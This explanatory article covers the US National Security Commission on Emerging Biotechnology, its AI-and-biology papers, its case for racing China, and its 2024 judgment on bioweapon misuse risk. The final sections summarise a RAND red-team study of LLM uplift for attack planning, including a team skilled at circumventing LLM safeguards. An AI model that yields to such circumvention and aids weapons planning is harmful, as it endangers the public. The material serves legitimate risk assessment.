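# AI in the work of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

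## What the commission was and what it published on AI

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary body that the US Congress created to advise it on biotechnology and national security. Biotechnology here means designing and engineering living systems, for example to make crops that need less water, microbes that produce chemicals, or therapies that repair a faulty gene. Much of what the commission has published since it started in 2022 concerns artificial intelligence, because AI models can now predict how proteins behave and propose new ones. The commission calls this combination AIxBio and wants the United States to develop it quickly, with light oversight. Several biosecurity organizations, which work to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, want mandatory safeguards on the same tools.

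### Mandate and members

Congress established the commission in Section 1091 of the fiscal year 2022 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Pandora Report (2025), a biosecurity newsletter, traces the decision to concern in both parties and both chambers, and says Congress modeled the commission partly on the earlier National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

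The stated purpose of the commission in its founding text, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), is to examine emerging biotechnology, and make recommendations about it, as it bears on the work of the Department of Defense. The list of things to consider is much wider than that purpose, with eleven named topics and a twelfth for anything else the commissioners think relevant to national security. Seven of the eleven are about growth and competition: the global standing of US biotechnology, ways to keep a technological lead, foreign investment and cooperation, basic research, development and testing, the workforce, and data sharing among government, industry and universities. The other four are the risks of military uses, ethical and environmental questions, international standards (including "digital biosecurity"), and ways of managing a fast-changing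 technology. The assignment therefore leaned toward advancing the field from the start, which is relevant to the commission's views on regulation.

Congress did not name artificial intelligence anywhere in the section, but the commissioners could still consider it under data sharing, the catch-all topic, or the phrase "associated technologies", which recurs throughout.

The commission is advisory. It sends its reports to the President and the congressional defense committees, but it cannot regulate companies, fund programs or require Congress to vote on anything. Any federal department must give it the information its chair requests, and the Secretary of Defense must cooperate with it fully and on time. It can hire staff and consultants, borrow personnel from agencies, and accept donated goods and services, but not money.

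The law provides for twelve commissioners. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each chose one sitting member of their own chamber and one outsider. The party leaders of the House and Senate chose the other four. The four sitting members of Congress were Senators Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) and Alex Padilla (Democrat, California) and Representatives Stephanie Bice (Republican, Oklahoma) and Ro Khanna (Democrat, California). Senator Todd Young's office (2022) announced them on March 18, 2022, along with four outsiders, including Alexander Titus of Google Research and Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The commission's members of Congress introduce bills, which the commission itself cannot do.

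Inside Defense reported that the last four commissioners were named nine months later. The leaders were chosen at the same time. Kelly became chair. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), the vice chair was Michelle Rozo, a former director for technology and national security on the National Security Council.

Kelly gave up the chair in 2024. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024), dated September 12, gives only Kelly's own reason, a return to "focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo". The head of a biotechnology company therefore led the commission while it produced its interim report and its AI papers, and a sitting senator led it when it published its final report. Ginkgo has an interest in what the commission recommends, and it endorsed a 2026 bill, based on a commission recommendation, to sequence the genomes of organisms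 on public lands. That does not show that Kelly biased any finding, and Congress had asked for people with relevant professional experience, who tend to work for organizations with a stake in the field.

Sources differ on how many commissioners there were after that. In April 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* gave the statutory figure of twelve. NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists eleven, four from Congress and seven others, and Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* gives the same split. The commission's own count is probably right, since Kelly's departure would account for the difference.

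### How long it lasts

Congress originally wanted an interim report within one year of the commission's establishment and a final report within two. The commission was to close eighteen months after the final report. The timetable soon slipped, and when the interim report came out in December 2023, the commission expected to run until June 2026.

On October 1, 2024, Khanna introduced a bill to change the commission's terms again, U.S. Congress' *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024). It would have added six months to the three-year deadline for the final report, so Congress must already have extended the original two-year deadline. It would also have made late appointments valid, whereas the founding text let a seat lapse if nobody filled it within 45 days. Finally, it would have replaced the eighteen-month rule with a fixed end date of December 31, 2026.

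The commission's statutory authority now expires on December 31, 2026, according to its September 2026 newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). Under the old rule it would have closed on October 8, 2026, eighteen months after its final report, but its list of publications has five entries after that day, the latest a newsletter of November 4. The commission still exists in early December 2026. Since the final report, it has drafted bills, promoted them in Congress and toured the country, stopping in 27 states by August.

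### The documents and their standing

The commission's publications on AI differ in how far the commissioners stand behind them.

The interim report came first. According to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), the commission sent it to the President and the two Armed Services Committees in December 2023 and made it public early in 2024. Congress had required the report, so it is an official product of the commission.

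Four white papers on AIxBio followed in January 2024, each about two pages long. One introduces the subject, one surveys uses in medicine, farming and industry, one covers risks, and one covers policy options. All four are in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), a packet for a workshop on AI and automated laboratories held that April. Staff wrote the papers with input from the commissioners and attached a notice that the contents "do not necessarily represent positions officially adopted by the Commission". The policy paper only lists ideas under consideration. The risk paper's judgment that chatbots did not, at that time, significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon is therefore a staff assessment, which the commissioners did not formally adopt in that paper.

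Later in 2024 the commission published shorter papers on related subjects, including the security of gene synthesis (the manufacture of custom DNA) in April and June, and data standards for AIxBio in June.

NSCEB published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on April 8, 2025. It is the most authoritative of the set. The commission drew on more than 1,800 consultations and on both classified and public material, and it made 49 recommendations to Congress under six headings, from national coordination to work with allies. The main recommendation is to spend at least $15 billion over five years. The recommendations are not binding, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, presented them as something Congress "might consider".

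The commission completed the report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). The report's description of American strengths therefore predates those cuts.

The commission has since reposted the report, still dated April 2025, apparently with almost no changes. The copy that NSCEB posted on September 30, 2025 contains 631,581 characters of text. The July 2026 copy contains 631,626, a net gain of 45, and has the same opening pages. Forty-five characters is about enough for a corrected reference or a reworded phrase, but not for a new recommendation. The comparison does not include the April 2025 file, so it cannot rule out edits in the first few months.

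### Language models and biological design tools

Staff organized the January 2024 papers around a distinction between two kinds of AI model. They took the distinction from Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT learns mainly from written text, most of it from the internet, and answers in plain language. A student can ask it what a protein is, and a technician can describe an experiment that keeps failing and ask what to try next. Users need no training, which is a large part of the appeal. As of January 2024, the staff found the scientific answers sometimes very helpful and sometimes wildly wrong.

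A biological design tool (BDT) learns from biological data, such as genetic sequences, microscope images or the three-dimensional structures of molecules, and produces predictions or designs. The best-known example is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind. A protein is a long chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does in the body. Researchers give AlphaFold the order of the units, and the model predicts the folded shape. The alternative is to work out the shape of each protein in the laboratory, one at a time. According to the National Academies' packet, scientists had determined around 100,000 structures by experiment, compared with billions of known protein sequences. Many drugs work by fitting a protein's shape, so a good prediction can save months.

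Other tools go beyond prediction. ProGen, a model from Salesforce's research group, generates proteins that do not exist in nature. The company Protera used AI to find proteins that keep bread fresh for longer.

The staff also wrote that anyone can query a chatbot, while using a BDT required knowledge of both biology and computer science. Much of the commission's early thinking about risk relies on this difference, which was already shrinking when the staff wrote. They noted that one company had announced a chatbot that operates a suite of BDTs for the user.

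### From committee markup to law, and then to money

The commission can only recommend, so its ideas must be included in a bill to become law. The NDAA is the obvious choice because it reliably passes. The act for fiscal 2022 was the 61st in as many years, according to *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (McGarry, 2022), an overview for the Congressional Research Service.

The process begins with the President's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then each write their own version of the bill and hold a markup, where members propose changes and vote on them. Each version goes to its full chamber. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences, both chambers vote on the resulting text, and the President signs it. A provision that survives markup in one committee has no legal force yet, and negotiators may drop it months later with little explanation.

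The House and Senate skipped the formal negotiating conference for the act that created the commission, according to the National Guard Association's *FY22 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). They worked out a compromise text, which the House passed on December 7, 2021 and the Senate on December 15. For the fiscal 2025 act, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* reports that the House agreed to the text on December 11, 2024 by 281 votes to 140, the Senate agreed on December 18 by 85 to 14, and President Biden signed it on December 23.

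Committees also publish reports alongside their bills, with instructions to agencies. Congress does not enact these reports, so an agency breaks no statute by ignoring one, though few agencies want to displease the people who set their budgets. NSCEB (2026) therefore overstated the reports' legal force when it told readers of its July 2026 newsletter that such language in spending bills has "the weight of law" once the bill leaves committee.

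Even a signed NDAA does not fund anything by itself. It authorizes programs and often suggests sums for them, but the money comes from appropriations, which separate committees write into a separate law. According to the summary in LegiList's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the fiscal 2025 act authorizes appropriations but provides no budget authority (the legal power to commit federal funds). For example, Congress could authorize the Department of Energy to build the Web of Biological Data, the commission's proposed single entry point to research data, and specify a sum in the law, but the appropriators could still provide half that sum or nothing.

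## The commission's case for leading in AI-enabled biology

The commission wants this money because it expects AI to change what biologists can do and fears that the first country to achieve this will stay ahead. Its staff made that argument cautiously in January 2024, and the commissioners made it much more boldly in April 2025.

### From discovery to design

Biologists have mostly studied what nature already contains. In its final report, NSCEB argues that AI, engineering and automation are turning biology into "a field of design", in which people decide what they want and then build it. It compares this change to earlier ones in chemistry in the 1880s, when chemical engineering led to plastics and synthetic fibers, and in physics in the 1940s, which led to semiconductors and the atomic bomb.

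Biology has been slower to change because living things are so complicated. Humans have about 20,000 genes, most of the proteins they encode do several jobs, and the same DNA has different effects in hundreds of types of cell. Engineers who alter one thing cannot easily tell what else will change. The commission expects AI to get around this, because a model trained on enough data can predict the effect of a change even if nobody understands the mechanism. AlphaFold is its main example. By the commission's figures, a single protein could take 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one, yet AlphaFold predicts most structures to within the width of an atom.

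AlphaFold is also a very favorable example. Protein folding is a well-defined problem with an answer that laboratories can check. The model also learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that scientists had spent decades determining and documenting to a strict standard. The commission acknowledges that AlphaFold depended heavily on that collection, and much of the commission's AI program aims to build similar ones. Without them, the claim that AI will progress from predicting protein shapes to modeling whole cells is a forecast.

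### The "ChatGPT moment" and the permanent lead

The commission calls the breakthrough it expects a "ChatGPT moment". Staff used the phrase in NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), the first of the four AI papers, for a model or suite of models that would transform all of biotechnology and make research faster and more accessible to people in industry. They wrote that it had not happened yet but was close. The commissioners were more certain in the final report, writing that the moment will come and that the United States "will never catch up" if China reaches it first.

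The commissioners give several reasons why a lead might last. The leading country could control the patents and the factories. In a crisis, it could cut off its rivals' medicines, much as China cut off US access to gallium and germanium, two semiconductor materials, in late 2024. Its laboratories would train more students, who would expand the industry further. It would also shape how everyone else uses the technology, for decades or even centuries.

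The commission also gives a defensive reason, which is probably the best part of its argument. Tools that could help someone design a pathogen can also help scientists design vaccines and tests against it. According to NSCEB, the State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, and that some Chinese research may violate the treaty banning such weapons. If the United States held back from AI-enabled biology, none of those countries would have to stop, and Americans would be slower to respond to an attack.

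On this reasoning, failing to use AI is itself a security risk. In the first AI paper, staff listed three risks in this order: "not taking advantage of AI tools," inaccurate outputs, and the development of a harmful biological agent. Staff did not say that they had ranked the three, so the order may mean little, though lists of a technology's dangers seldom start with using too little of it.

The weakest step in the commission's argument is the claim that the lead would be permanent. Its own history of aviation suggests otherwise, since Americans were the first to fly, fell behind in military aircraft before the First World War, and caught up in time to benefit in the Second. ChatGPT is not a good precedent either, because competitors, including Baidu in China, unveiled their own chatbots within months. A temporary lead could still matter a great deal if a war or a pandemic happened during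 it, and that is a good reason to invest.

### What the tools do

The second AI paper, in the National Academies' packet, gives eleven examples of AI used in biotechnology, more than half of them about health.

Drug discovery is the most developed of these uses. Chemists need a molecule that acts on a particular target in the body, and testing candidates in the laboratory is slow. AI models can screen millions of compounds on a computer, so chemists only have to make and test the most promising ones. Researchers also use AI to look for new targets. The ATOM Alliance, a public-private partnership, used an AI platform to improve an existing cancer drug, and the first AI-designed drugs entered clinical trials in the two years before the paper came out. In 2023 Insilico Medicine, which has research facilities in Hong Kong, announced what NSCEB calls the first fully AI-generated drug, a treatment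 for a deadly lung disease. AI shortens the search for a candidate, but trials in patients can still take years.

Protein design is AlphaFold's task in reverse. A model such as ProGen starts with the function a researcher wants and proposes a new sequence that might perform it. Researchers must then make the protein in the laboratory and test it. The American scientist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins with computers. The commission hopes that custom proteins will one day separate rare earth elements from mining waste, which would reduce US dependence on China for those materials.

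On pandemics, staff cited a tool from Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford that forecasts which new variants of viruses such as influenza and HIV are likely to pose a threat. Developers could then start on a vaccine before the variant spreads. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a program, GUIDE, for rapidly designing and testing antibodies. Staff wrote that AI-enabled tools could prevent the next pandemic, but these two examples don't support a claim that strong, because someone still has to manufacture the vaccine or antibody and get it to people.

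Autonomous laboratories combine AI with robots that carry out experiments and analyze the results, which frees scientists from repetitive work. The paper's example is Emerald Cloud Labs, where robots make and check proteins and DNA. By mid-2026 such laboratories were running experiments around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, according to a *Scientific American* article that NSCEB excerpted in its July newsletter. The article also raised the question of whether the laboratories could be trusted to produce correct results.

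In that newsletter, the commission was still arguing for the data that "future AI models" would need to make breakthroughs in medicine, farming and industry. It did not claim that the ChatGPT moment had arrived.

### From "still" ahead to three years left

In the December 2023 interim report, the commission's leaders called the United States "still the global biotechnology leader" but warned that time was short. Sixteen months later, in the opening letter of the final report, Young and Rozo revised that judgment, writing, "We now believe the United States is falling behind in key areas". The commission said the country had three years to act.

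Later chapters of the final report describe the US position more favorably than the letter and summary do. In one, NSCEB writes that the United States "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology" for now, and in another that it leads in research and development, although the lead is slipping. These statements do not strictly contradict the letter, because a country can lead overall and trail in some areas. Neither the summary nor the introduction includes a calculation to support the figure of three years. It may be a sensible judgment by people who have seen classified material, but outsiders cannot check it.

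The warnings continued in December 2025, when staff wrote in NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) that the window was closing "far faster than anticipated". In an NSCEB press release of June 2026, Young said that "we are starting to fall behind on innovation and scale-up", which is if anything milder than the letter of April 2025. In August, Rozo (2026) told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party had deliberately bet on biotechnology, and asked whether the United States would act with the same urgency.

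The July newsletter also included a Reuters report on a survey that found the United States still ahead in biotech innovation but China catching up. China clearly led two of the survey's six sectors, clinical development and supply chain. These results fit the commission's phrase about "key areas," though neither sector is AI.

### The evidence on China

The final report has little evidence about Chinese AI in biology. Its main example is BioMap, which Baidu's chief executive founded and which has offices in Beijing, Suzhou, Hong Kong and Palo Alto. BioMap announced the first life-science AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and calls it the largest of its kind. In 2024 the company agreed with a government-owned fund to start an accelerator program for biocomputing in Hong Kong.

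BioMap shows that Chinese companies are serious about the field and have government support, but not that they are ahead. The claim about the model's size comes from the company itself, and a larger model is not necessarily better. The commission's passage on BioMap would be stronger if it compared how well BioMap's model and the best American models predict the results of the same experiments.

The evidence on Chinese biotechnology in general is much stronger. NSCEB reports that in 2010 US researchers wrote 45 percent of the world's most highly cited synthetic biology papers and Chinese researchers wrote 13 percent. By 2023 the US share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. A change that large is hard to dismiss, even though citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Companies headquartered in China started 3 percent of the world's drug trials in 2013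 and 28 percent in 2023.

The December 2025 paper has newer figures, almost all on drug development. In 2022, Chinese companies received 5 percent of licensing deals worth at least $50 million upfront, in which one company pays another for the right to develop or sell its drug. Their share was 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025. NSCEB calls this a rise to "dominance", which is too strong a word for 42 percent in a single quarter. China also listed more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 for the United States.

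Staff attribute much of this to regulation. Approval to begin a trial in China often used to take more than a year, but since 2018 a company has been able to start if the regulator does not object within a set period. Faster trials give a startup early results to show investors and buyers. The United States could respond by changing its own trial rules, but an AI breakthrough would do little about those rules.

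In June 2026 the commission published *U.S. vs. China*, which compares what the two governments have done on strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. The commission concludes that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook". That gets the chronology backward for several policies, since China founded its national gene bank about a decade ago and, by the commission's own account, has given biotechnology priority for 20 years. The comparison is also uneven. The commission notes that none of three planned US pilot factories is operating yet, but credits China with a 2025 announcement that 43 companies would help build such plants, without saying whether any of the plants is operating.

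In its endnotes, NSCEB reports that many of the government funds China uses to invest in strategic industries fail because of timid partners and illicit use of the money. It also cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's life-science research depends on US biological datasets. If that is roughly correct, China has a serious weakness in data, the resource AI models need most. Beijing knows this, and its 2026 Five-Year Plan calls for a national data system and a framework for AI training data.

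Other analysts rate China's biotech sector less highly. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, reports the same growth in Chinese licensing deals as the final report, from 15 in 2019 to 33 in 2023, but finds America still ahead at turning science into products. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, sees the country's main strengths in areas where low cost matters, such as drug ingredients, contract research and improved versions of existing treatments. *From copycats to cutting edge*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, puts China's share of the global biotech market in 2024 at about 4.8 percent, against 35 percent for the United States. Market share lags behind research, so these figures reflect China's current position better than they predict its position in 2035.

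ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* argues that biotechnology is too varied for one policy and that each sector needs its own analysis, including of developments in China. For example, the commission has shown that China is catching up in drugs and has passed the United States in clinical trials, but it has not shown which country leads in biological AI models.

### Innovating faster

The commission proposes a "two-track strategy: make America innovate faster, and slow China down". Staff had already listed ideas for the first track in the fourth AI paper, which sorts eleven policy options by purpose.

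| Purpose | Options in the fourth AI paper |
|---|---|
| Promote US innovation (7) | Central office for biological data; dedicated high-performance computing; pilot of a national AI research resource for biotechnology; network of cloud labs; AIxBio consortium; international working group; public-private "sandbox" for defense uses |
| Oversee AI models (2) | Guidance on publishing potentially harmful algorithms; independent group to assess the risks of models |
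| Assess future risk (2) | Yearly intelligence assessment of threats and countermeasures; analysis of US standing against its adversaries |

Innovation has seven options, while oversight and future risk have two each. These counts show where staff had the most ideas, but they don't measure how much each option would cost or how strongly anyone supported it. One independent group with real access to AI models could matter more than several pilot programs.

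The categories also overlap. Staff listed the analysis of US standing under future risk, but its stated purpose is to set oversight at a level that does not give away a competitive advantage. Counting it as a competition measure would bring the total to eight out of eleven. But staff also recommended cloud labs partly because they would be safe and secure places to work. The paper clearly leans toward innovation but does not reject oversight.

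### Slowing China down

Restricting China is more contentious than speeding up American research, which most people would support. The final report discusses restrictions mainly in section 3.3. Two of that section's four recommendations would limit China's access to American money and equipment. The other two would add biotechnology to military wargames and improve intelligence on what adversaries are doing with it.

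The recommendation on US investment in Chinese biotechnology is the only one of the four that the commission says Congress "must" adopt. It would require US investors to notify the government when they put money into certain kinds of Chinese biotechnology. Experts told the commission that about 20 percent of transactions involving US investment in China do not report a value, so officials do not know how much money is involved. After a year the Treasury would report to Congress, which could then consider screening or banning some investments. As of September 2026, the existing rules on outbound investment did not generally cover biotechnology, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, although the Treasury could add it and bills in both chambers would add it explicitly.

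NSCEB is more tentative about equipment, recommending that the Department of Commerce "consider" blocking sales of specific, highly sophisticated items to the whole of China, as it did with advanced chips in 2022. The chip controls had some effect because only a few allied countries make the necessary machines. Biotechnology has few such chokepoints. NSCEB explains that much of the field's value is in people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which export controls cannot easily contain, and that equipment controls would probably delay China less than the chip controls did. It wants the department to drop controls that stop working. This position is sensible, but it falls well short of NSCEB's promise in the summary to slow China down.

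In other chapters, the commission recommends limiting China's access to sensitive US biological data and restricting the use of certain Chinese suppliers. The BIOSECURE Act, an earlier bill that some commissioners had endorsed, proposed similar measures but had not passed when the commission reported. Restrictions on data can have side effects. The commission says China is building its own network of biological data partly because the United States has restricted Chinese scientists' access to biomedical datasets.

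Restrictions could nevertheless hurt China's industry. MERICS argues that Chinese biotech needs foreign markets and investors, especially for its most advanced products, and that without them it could be confined to the lower and middle parts of the supply chain. But restrictions would also hurt Americans. *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reported that investors, executives and analysts feared that blanket bans on deals with Chinese companies would hold back US entrepreneurs. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) makes the broader argument that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, especially between the US and China. The commission partly accepts this, which is why it wants narrow export controls and new markets for the small companies that would lose Chinese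 customers.

### Objections to the race

BioCentury observed that the commission treats biotechnology as a zero-sum game, in which any Chinese gain is an American loss. Medicine does not usually work that way, since a cancer drug from Shanghai can also treat patients in Ohio. The commission counters with a scenario at the start of its final report, in which China develops such a drug and withholds it during a crisis over Taiwan. The commissioners state that the scenario is fictional, but it reflects a real dependence on Chinese suppliers. Their principles also include working with China "where prudent" on biosafety and biosecurity.

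Another objection is that racing could make biological weapons more likely. The commission raised a version of this objection in its interim report, where it promised to keep in mind that other nations might misinterpret US activities, including civilian ones. It added that a shared understanding of each country's civilian work could help prevent escalation. In the final report, the commissioners wrote that America must keep "superior and overwhelming capabilities" in biotechnology, which a Chinese general could easily misread.

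Nathan Paxton develops the point in *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats. Paxton argues that governments have no obvious reason to want biological weapons, which are slow and unpredictable, but that their decisions depend on how leaders see their rivals, and leaders tend to assume the worst. China may regard being locked out of a powerful dual-use technology as a threat, whatever Washington says about its intentions, and may revise its view of what the United States plans to do with biology. Each side's precautions then alarm the other, which political scientists call a security dilemma.

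The commission can point out that the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and led the negotiations for the treaty that bans them, while the Soviet Union signed the treaty and was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987. American restraint did not prevent that. But the Soviet case also gives Beijing a reason to doubt anyone's assurances, including American ones. Paxton argues from theory and offers no evidence of what Chinese leaders think. The argument also depends on the United States pursuing superiority without comprehensive safeguards that China can see. A country could try to lead and also adopt such safeguards, so the objection applies less to the race than to how Washington runs it. The two sides disagree about how far competition should limit oversight.

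The hardest objection for the commission to answer is that the United States is holding itself back. The final report blames the country for "tripping over our own shoelaces", with federal research spending down from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent. The Trump administration's research cuts came after the commissioners had finished writing, and BioCentury found it unclear how their plan fitted with an effort to shrink the government. In May 2026, the think tank FDD (2026) told the US International Trade Commission that federal science funding had not kept pace with the field and that institutional uncertainty had harmed long-term investment, though most of its testimony was about the threat from China.

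A supporter of the commission could fairly reply that the cuts make its call for spending more urgent. But the cuts also make the second track look less important. If American laboratories lose money and staff because of decisions in Washington, slowing China down will not restore them.

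## The commission's 2024 assessment of misuse risk

How much oversight AI-enabled biology needs depends partly on how much harm it makes possible. At first the commission spent little time on that question. The three chapters of plans in its interim report of December 2023 total nineteen pages, and the one on misuse takes up less than three.

### The interim report's open question

The commissioners noted that other advisory groups had already worked extensively on defense against biological weapons. In the interim report, which the National Academies reprinted in full, they said they would focus on whether new technologies "may raise or lower barriers" to developing such weapons, or to causing harm with biotechnology in other ways. New technologies can raise barriers because they also help defenders. Among other examples, the commissioners cited testing wastewater for early signs of a biological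 threat.

In 2024, the commission planned to spend the next year studying how emerging technologies change the ease of misuse and working through scenarios in which existing proposals fail for lack of resources, oversight or coordination. The misuse chapter refers to AI only indirectly, through the convergence of biology with other technologies. AI safeguards appear in one sentence of the innovation chapter, where the commissioners wrote that people could misuse advanced computing systems and that "we need to understand what protections could or should be adopted".

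The staff offered a more definite answer a month later.

### Tool, skill and intent

NSCEB's third AI paper, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), suggests that policymakers judge risk by three factors: the type of tool (LLM or BDT), the user's skill with biological experiments, and whether the user intends harm. Staff combined the first two in a four-cell table, paraphrased here.

| User | With an LLM | With a BDT |
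|---|---|---|
| Amateur | **Advantages:** may help compile information; can summarize what is known about pathogens and suggest known methods of development and dispersal. **Risk:** could make novices believe they know everything a bioweapon requires | **Advantage:** probably out of reach without deep expertise in biology and computer science. **Risk:** none of concern currently |
| Expert | **Advantages:** may help compile information or troubleshoot experiments; could help brainstorm ideas for developing or dispersing new pathogens or toxins. **Risk:** none of concern currently | **Advantage:** could shorten research by targeting experiments better. **Risks:** could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening or detection; small chance of harmful properties nobody intended, because of flawed training data |

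The table does not include the third factor, intent. Staff thought it was hard to determine but still important, partly because well-meaning people can also do damage. For example, a model trained on incomplete or biased data could lead a researcher to accidentally make something more harmful, and a safeguard that screens only for malicious users would miss this.

The heading "Advantages" is confusing. Under it, staff listed help with ideas for dispersing new pathogens, and in the same cell they reported no risk of concern. They may have meant advantages to an attacker, since they adapted the table from Steph Batalis's "Impact of AI on Biological Misuse". But most of the other entries are ordinary scientific benefits, and "none of concern" makes even less sense if the heading refers to an attacker's advantages. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk* concluded that a chatbot would not fundamentally change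 what an expert can do, which probably explains the entry. But it also discussed brainstorming as a possible contribution to misuse, and a policymaker who only skimmed the commission's table would take brainstorming for a benefit.

### Where the distinction came from

Batalis's explainer cites Jonas Sandbrink of the University of Oxford, whose *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" (BDTs) and argued that they create a different danger from LLMs. LLMs could lower the barrier to misuse by making existing capabilities available to more people, while BDTs could raise the ceiling of harm by allowing skilled people to do worse things than anyone could do before. Other researchers soon used the distinction. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), for example, argued that proposed regulations written mainly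 for LLMs might work less well for BDTs.

Sandbrink's original also has four cells, but they compare worlds with and without LLMs and with and without BDTs. One cell therefore describes a world with both, Sandbrink's worst case, where the maximum possible harm is greater and more people can cause it. The commission's table omits this case because it assumes that each user has one tool or the other.

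Sandbrink described the risks as "still largely speculative" and asked for studies to measure how much AI helps compared with using the internet.

### The main finding

Staff concluded that, at that time, LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". They gave two reasons. First, LLMs offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. Someone might use a chatbot to find out quickly which mutation makes a virus spread faster, but the answer is already in published papers. Second, putting such a mutation into a virus takes extensive hands-on training, which a chatbot cannot provide. Staff also advised developers to think about guardrails before more sophisticated models could generate new insights.

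The finding applies only to LLMs as they were in January 2024, not to BDTs. Staff thought malicious experts could use BDTs to design new pathogens, get past the screening of DNA orders, or produce weapons more efficiently.

Two sources support the finding: an op-ed in *Foreign Policy*, also by Batalis, and an experiment by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The commission's assessment of LLMs therefore depends heavily on one analyst and one experiment. According to CSET, the Georgetown center where Batalis works, she used the op-ed to recommend screening orders for custom DNA more tightly and considering how accessible scientific knowledge is outside chatbots.

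Batalis was also less certain than the staff. She agreed that information was easy to find and that laboratory work was harder, but she wrote that it was "unclear whether or by how much" chatbots were better than an internet search. Unlike the staff, she took the public availability of dangerous knowledge as a reason for safeguards at every stage, with or without AI. Her explainer could not support a finding of no significant increase, so that finding rested on the experiment.

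Others were more worried in 2023. Science|Business reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July of a "substantial" risk within two to three years, when a chatbot might be able to guide users through every step of making a bioweapon. This forecast does not contradict a finding about the present. Sandbrink described an exercise in which chatbots helped students with no scientific training identify dangerous pathogens and ways to acquire them within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added.

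### The RAND experiment

The RAND study did have a comparison group. It was also very new when staff cited it, since RAND announced the results in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), dated January 25.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers played attackers to test whether LLMs provide uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI tool. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack on behalf of one of four fictional groups: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. For each group, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two LLMs, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours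 of work per person.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* into a viability score using their geometric mean, √(*b* × *o*). This formula penalizes lopsided plans, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on each gets a 3, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

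| Access | Red cells | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either LLM | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the LLMs had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so these differences could easily be due to chance. No plan counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues also read the chat logs and found some troubling answers, but judged that these generally matched what anyone could find online.

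RAND added three cells to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen, although both had an LLM. The third cell was skilled at getting around LLM safeguards and produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. That score is probably too high, because only four experts rated the plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the logs and interviews, the cell seems to have done well by reading the academic literature carefully, with little help from the LLM. This result supports the staff's first reason.

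History also suggests that such attacks are difficult. RAND counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about 50 years, or roughly 0.02 percent (the study misstates it as 0.0001 percent). The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero.

### What the experiment could miss

With only twelve red cells, the study could detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, but not a much smaller one. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would be more than a fifth of the internet-only average, which many people would call significant in the everyday sense. The results make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

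The RAND study also can't settle whether LLMs help amateurs, the group staff worried about in the LLM column of their table. RAND suggested that each red cell include someone with relevant biology experience. The two cells without such a person did badly, but RAND had no similar cell using only the internet, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without an LLM.

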